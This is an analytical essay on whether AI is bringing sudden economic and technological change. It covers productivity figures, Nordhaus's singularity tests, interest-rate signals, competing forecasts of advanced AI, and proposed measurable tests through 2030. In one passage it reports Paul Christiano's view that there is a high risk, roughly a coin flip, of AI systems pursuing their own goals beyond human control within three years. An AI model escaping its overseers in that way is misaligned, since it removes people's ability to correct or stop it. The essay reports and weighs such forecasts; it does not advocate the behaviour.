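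The figures for working hours make it hard to attribute the whole gain to AI. Suppose the share of hours involving AI rose by three percentage points during 2025, roughly the pace of the first half. To add 1.3 points to national productivity growth, AI would have to make those hours more than 40% more productive on average. AI speeds up some tasks that much, but The Economist describes most use as discrete tasks, such as help with writing. One good year is also well within the normal variation in productivity growth, so confirming a lasting change may take several years.

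Economists also disagree about how much AI investment added to US growth in 2025. Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth*, reports estimates ranging from very little to half or more of the total. Much of the dispute concerns imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import. The chip itself therefore adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), although building the data centre around it does. Whatever its effect on GDP, spending on building AI isn't evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

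### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) proposes a way to look for a take-off in ordinary economic statistics. He considers what would happen if "information capital", such as computers and software, could increasingly replace workers. Machines would then help produce more machines, and the number of people would no longer limit output. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

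His results rest mostly on American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | Growth is speeding up | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Owners of capital receive a rising share | Weakly positive |
| Capital compared with output | The ratio is rising at an accelerating pace | Negative |
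| Information capital | It makes up a rising share of all capital | Weakly positive |
| Hidden productivity | Industries that use computers show large unexplained gains | Negative |

The last test addresses the claim that official statistics miss the benefits of technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them should be producing more than their recorded inputs can explain. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

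Even the two positive tests put the singularity far away. Capital's share of income was about 40% and rising by about half a point a year, and in his model growth becomes explosive when the share passes roughly 80%. At that rate, it would reach 80% in about 2100. But this estimate assumes a constant rate of increase, which is an odd way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate. In one of his simulations, growth stays unremarkable for decades and then soars after about 70 years, so reassuring early figures would be expected even if a singularity were coming.

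Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators. It has fixed rules for how strongly each one must move to count as evidence, and it records the verdicts over time, which makes it harder to pick out one encouraging number. The lab cautions that even positive results would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove that it is coming.

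Some indicators have probably moved towards a singularity since Nordhaus wrote. Ovide puts the big technology companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $700 billion, which should raise the share of information capital. If productivity keeps growing as it did in 2025, the productivity test could turn positive as well. But all six tests respond only after AI has changed the wider economy, so an intelligence explosion inside one company could be well under way before any of them changed.

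### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might give earlier warning, because prices depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would already be high.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now. They would rather borrow and spend, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should push rates up, so the test doesn't depend on whether investors think AI will turn out well. The standard formula for the first case is

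real interest rate = ρ + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

where ρ measures impatience and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who is getting richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 7% gives 8%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and his colleagues also found that real rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth.

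Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid a real rate of about 1.5% when the argument was made, and about 2.6% in August 2025. Both rates are far below 8%, so investors as a whole weren't expecting the kind of growth ARK predicts.

The test is much weaker against someone who thinks an explosion is merely possible. Suppose investors give it a probability *p*. If it happens, a dollar from the bond will be worth almost nothing to people who are by then very rich (or dead), so the bond's price today depends almost entirely on the chance that it doesn't happen. For a bond that makes a single payment in *T* years, the most that the possibility can add to the yearly rate is

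−ln(1 − p) / T

| Probability of an explosion | Most it can add to a 10-year rate | Most it can add to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

By this formula, a rise of one point in the 30-year rate could mean that investors have raised their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from zero to about one in four. Government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move rates by that much, so nobody can tell the cause from the rate alone. Low rates are good evidence that few investors are confident of explosive growth, but they can't show that investors think it very unlikely.

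Investors could also be wrong. Share prices were still near record highs in mid-February 2020, weeks after China had locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, to contain the new coronavirus. A trader who expects an AI take-off can bet on higher interest rates, but may lose money for years first. The winnings would also be useless if the take-off led to catastrophe. The few people who know most about unreleased AI models have too little money to move the world's bond markets by themselves.

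Investors are spending so much on AI that it is harder to argue they haven't noticed it. But someone can buy shares in an AI company because they expect it to take business from other firms, without expecting the whole economy to grow much faster.

### Abrupt change with few users

AI needs fewer users to change AI research than to change any other area. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up concerns a single company, and it would hold even if no other firm used AI. Mathematics can also change without wide adoption, because one laboratory can publish hundreds of proofs. An AI can break into the computer systems of an organisation that has never adopted it. Investors can change their minds about an industry in a day.

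A single occupation could also change quickly while national adoption is low. If power users' methods spread through software firms in two or three years, programmers would experience a sudden transition, but the national figures might barely move. If firms that make up 2% of the economy tripled their output, total output would rise by only 4%.

After five years, an economy growing at 7% a year is about 21% larger than one growing at 3%. If firms that make up 2% of the economy supplied all of the difference, they would need to produce more than 11 times what they otherwise would, and find customers for it. Firms that make up 20% of the economy would only need to double their output, but adoption would then no longer be low.

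## How forecasters weigh the evidence, and what would settle it

Several prominent forecasters brought their dates for very advanced AI forward in November 2026, although no national statistic on adoption or productivity had changed. They were reacting mostly to METR's report on a single company. Large forecasting panels, which had last answered in the spring and summer, gave dates between 2028 and 2050. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some comes only from people predicting different things or attaching different conditions.

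### Who expects what, and when

The AI Futures Project makes one of the earliest forecasts. All contributors to its November update expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to his own summary, quoted by thezvi. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", able to automate all white-collar work, will exist before 2028.

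Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method that trains chatbots on human feedback, gave three public lectures in Toronto the same month. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He says no model or reference class could turn "high" into a number, but his own feeling is "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

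Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if development doesn't slow, thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That estimate is about what AI will be able to do by November 2027, so it doesn't conflict with the coin flip, which is about losing control.

Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown. Patel expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

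The panels are larger and more cautious. In late July, Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits them, had nearly two thousand forecasters on each of its two main questions about general AI. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast well, surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. It published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

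| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | An AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 by November 2027 | No slowdown |
| Thezvi | An AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
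| Patel | AI as good as the best expert in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 | None |
| FRI superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
| FRI experts | The same | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

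### How much of the gap comes from definitions

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart. The question with the later date is harder, mainly because it includes physical work, such as assembling a model car, as well as tests of knowledge and programming.

The difference was much bigger in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for general AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, as the AI Futures Project points out. The first definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second required them to do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers ought to be close. The answers also depended on whether the survey gave a year and asked for a probability, or the reverse. A 69-year gap caused by wording suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

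FRI's condition hides part of its panel's doubt. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If it does arrive by then, they think it is as likely to come before 2050 as after. Multiplying the two gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. (This is rough, because the medians of a group don't multiply exactly.)

The AI Futures Project's second milestone most closely matches FRI's definition, since both require AI to do essentially all professional work. The group gives it about even odds before 2028, while FRI's panels say 2047 and 2050. Differences in definition therefore explain little of the roughly twenty-year gap. The timing of the surveys explains a bit more, because FRI asked its questions months before METR's report. But in the spring, the AI Futures Project was already forecasting much earlier dates than FRI's panels.

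Definitions matter less to forecasters who expect a sudden transition. If an AI that automates AI research soon builds an AI that can do everything else, all the milestones fall within a year or two of one another. Forecasters who expect each field to need its own products, training and reorganisation spread the milestones over decades. The time between a forecaster's milestones can therefore be a better guide to the take-off they expect than the date of the first one.

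Forecasters who agree about the technology can also seem to disagree because their forecasts assume different conditions. Suppose two people agree that a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if governments or companies do. One reports the 60%. The other thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, so reports the average of the two, 35%.

### Forecasts that were too fast, and forecasts that were too slow

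The clearest failures among dated forecasts concern driverless cars. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened its Phoenix service to the public eight years later. In April 2019, Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

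*Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), by RethinkX, a think tank known for predicting rapid disruption, forecast that by 2030 fleets of driverless electric cars would supply 95% of the miles Americans travel by car, and that the number of cars on American roads would fall from 247 million to 44 million. Driverless taxis still supply a tiny share of those miles. But RethinkX also described its date as ten years after regulators approve driverless vehicles, so the forecast is hard to refute, because its defenders could argue that the ten years began later than expected.

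Brin's forecast of when the technology would exist was off by three years. Musk and RethinkX made much larger errors in forecasting how many people would be using it.

Whether events are ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it depends on which of its predictions one checks. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace it described. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario expected in March 2027, 23 months after its publication, would take 35 months and arrive in about March 2028. By November, they calculated that the speed-up AI gives to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the scenario overstates, by more than a hundredfold,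 the length of real tasks AI can now do.

The group has also revised its dates in both directions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo said progress seemed "somewhat slower" than the scenario and put his own prediction at around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep, from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had hardly changed.

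Forecasters can reasonably move their dates both earlier and later, because if they could predict the direction of their next revision, they should already have made it. But dates that move by years within a few months are a poor basis for a plan that works only if a particular date is right.

Forecasters who expected slower progress have recently done worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but they and Todd also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

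In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Individual records are just as uneven. Astral Codex Ten judged that Kokotajlo's 2021 post about the years to 2026 read like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, erred in both directions. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible. When it didn't come, he lowered his odds of full automation of AI research before 2028 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Several models in a row then beat his expectations, and he moved his dates earlier in Redwood Research's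 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He still expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

These results don't show that the boldest forecasters are the most skilful. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and it is close to a single observation because everyone who predicts fast progress looks good at once if progress is fast. A similar comparison of forecasts about driverless cars between 2015 and 2020 would have favoured the sceptics. The records are still a reason to treat two kinds of claim differently. Forecasters have lately underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks done on a computer, but they have often greatly overestimated how quickly machines would replace what people already use.

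AI may soon take over some of this work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. "When will superintelligence arrive if nobody slows down?" is a conditional question.

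### Counting the same evidence three times

New evidence should change a probability according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if a sudden transition is coming than if it isn't. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If a report has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 3 to 19, which is a probability of about 14%.

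Suppose two more reports reach the same conclusion. If each report uses its own data, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the probability rises to 59%. If all three use the same data, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 14%.

| How the three reports relate | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat the same data | 3 | 14% |
| The second and third add a little (ratios of 1.2 and 1.1) | 4 | 17% |
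| They are independent | 27 | 59% |

In November it was easy to mistake overlapping evidence for independent confirmation. METR published its assessment and its review of Anthropic's risk report on the same day, and both drew on the same visit and the same private data. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he had been looking at his own company's figures. The earlier estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration and METR's estimate of 1.9-fold come from successive versions of the same series of scores.

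The AI Futures Project then named METR's report as the biggest single influence on its new dates, and Christiano said it had changed his views more than anything else in the preceding days. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These views show that well-informed people draw strong conclusions from METR's evidence, but they were not reached separately, and none of them is a further measurement of Anthropic.

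Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the four people who wrote METR's assessment, also worked on the theoretical paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This overlap doesn't inflate the evidence for a take-off, because the paper found the feedback loop still too weak to sustain itself.

Lifland's change of view gives a rough idea of the likelihood ratio he would need from METR's report. A median of 2030 is compatible with, say, a 20% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027. Raising that chance to 55% takes a ratio of about five, which is high for a report whose public evidence has at least one less dramatic reading. Rodriguez recounts that Toby Ord attributes the jump at Mythos to a much larger training run, which leaves progress otherwise only about 1.4 times as fast.

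Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. That is fair, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so most outsiders should use a smaller ratio than METR's staff would.

Thezvi objects for a different reason. He thinks the report contained what anyone who believed the AI companies should have expected, and asks why people hadn't changed their minds months earlier. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio was near 1 for him. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had given about a 4% chance to benchmark trends speeding up as they did. But surprise alone doesn't determine how much to update, because an event with a 4% chance under every theory doesn't favor any of them.

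Some of the other evidence is closer to independent. Christiano's second reason for changing his mind was AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes a lecture in which he argued that AI had driven more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power.

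According to Rodriguez, Karthik Tadepalli also tested METR's finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His check doesn't depend on METR's judgement, though it covers many of the same models. The OpenAI and Google records that Naam analysed come from different companies and kinds of work, and are evidence of slower change. A forecaster might give the mathematics a ratio of 2 and the slow progress on real tasks a ratio of 0.5. Combined with the ratio of 3 for METR's report, these leave the probability at 14%.

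### Tests that could separate the three views

The first deadline is early 2027, by which time Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", meaning roughly the AI that Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt tried to make the prediction precise enough to check and thought it unlikely to come true. If it fails, those who expect a sudden transition could still be right, because few of them gave a date that early.

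Most other tests need someone to set a number now. For real work, the figure to follow is the length of research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, which was about 16 minutes in October 2026. By the end of 2028, it will reach about 24 hours if it doubles every four months, but only about 40 minutes if it doubles every 19 months, as the year's data suggest. That difference is large enough that it should be visible even if the companies change their methods somewhat.

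Benchmarks can test whether AI progress has sped up, but only if the test covers every developer. Otherwise, one company catching up could look like a take-off. METR's report dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, which makes testing easier because analysts can check that date against future models without correcting for a search across many possible dates. Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't imply a particular result on this test.

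Adoption and productivity are the best tests of their view. If the share of American firms using AI follows the S-curve implied by its rise from 18% to 22%, it will be about 40% at the end of 2028. American output per hour has mostly grown by 1.5–3% a year, and a four-year average can vary by about 0.7 points by chance. Growth would therefore have to exceed 4% before anyone could be confident of a break.

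A discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggests two more measures: controlled studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and whether revenue from AI coding looks likely to pass the combined income of all software engineers. Revenue already complicates the case for a sudden take-off. In their interview, Christiano and Patel discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

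A deliberate slowdown would make several of these results harder to interpret. Suppose time horizons double every four months, but companies pause for six months out of 24. The horizon then grows 23-fold instead of 64-fold, which on a chart looks like steady doubling every 5.3 months. Companies might also keep training models but not release them, in which case public scores would flatten while internal progress continued.

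A missed date would mean less, too. Suppose that without a slowdown, the chance of seeing no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 40% if the AI Futures Project's view is right and 95% if it is wrong. A miss would then be 2.4 times likelier if the view is wrong. If a slowdown raises those chances to 90% and 98%, a miss is only 1.1 times likelier and tells us almost nothing. (These numbers are made up.)

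Forecasters should say in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as a legal limit on training or a pause of at least three months at a leading company. They could also ask outside evaluators to record how much computing power and staff time each improvement took, which would show whether research had become more productive even while companies did less of it. A limit on new models would affect adoption less, because firms could keep learning to use the ones they have.

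The thresholds in the next table follow from the three camps' arguments, but none of the camps has endorsed the numbers. The "sudden transition" column combines the AI Futures Project's claims about AI with ARK Invest's claims about the economy. Those who doubt turning points mostly predict that an apparent break will fade, so their column often matches the one for gradual change. The first row is the best test of the doubters' view.

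| Date | What to check | Sudden transition | Gradual change | Doubt about turning points | Who would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Gain in the best ECI score from any developer during 2027, compared with the yearly average for 2024–2025 | At least twice as large | No prediction | Less than 1.5 times as large | Epoch AI |
| End of 2027 | Whether a leading AI company still needs people to direct its research | No | Yes | Yes, and forecasters have moved the date again | METR or another evaluator with inside access |
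| End of 2028 | Length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time | At least a full day's work | Under two hours | The doubling time hasn't changed since 2026 | OpenAI and Google, with an outside audit |
| End of 2028 | Share of US firms using AI | Above 60% | About 40% | About 40%, with no sudden bend | US Census Bureau |
| End of 2030 | Thresholds crossed outside AI, from a list of six fixed in January 2027 | At least three, on ARK's view; no prediction from the AI Futures Project | At most two | No more than separate forecasts for each would suggest | Energy agencies, regulators and independent judges |
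| End of 2030 | Average yearly growth in US output per hour, 2027–2030 | Above 4% | 1.5–3% | 1.5–3%, after revisions | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| End of 2030 | World economic growth in 2030 | About 7%, on ARK's view | About 3% | About 3% | IMF, with first estimates in 2031 |
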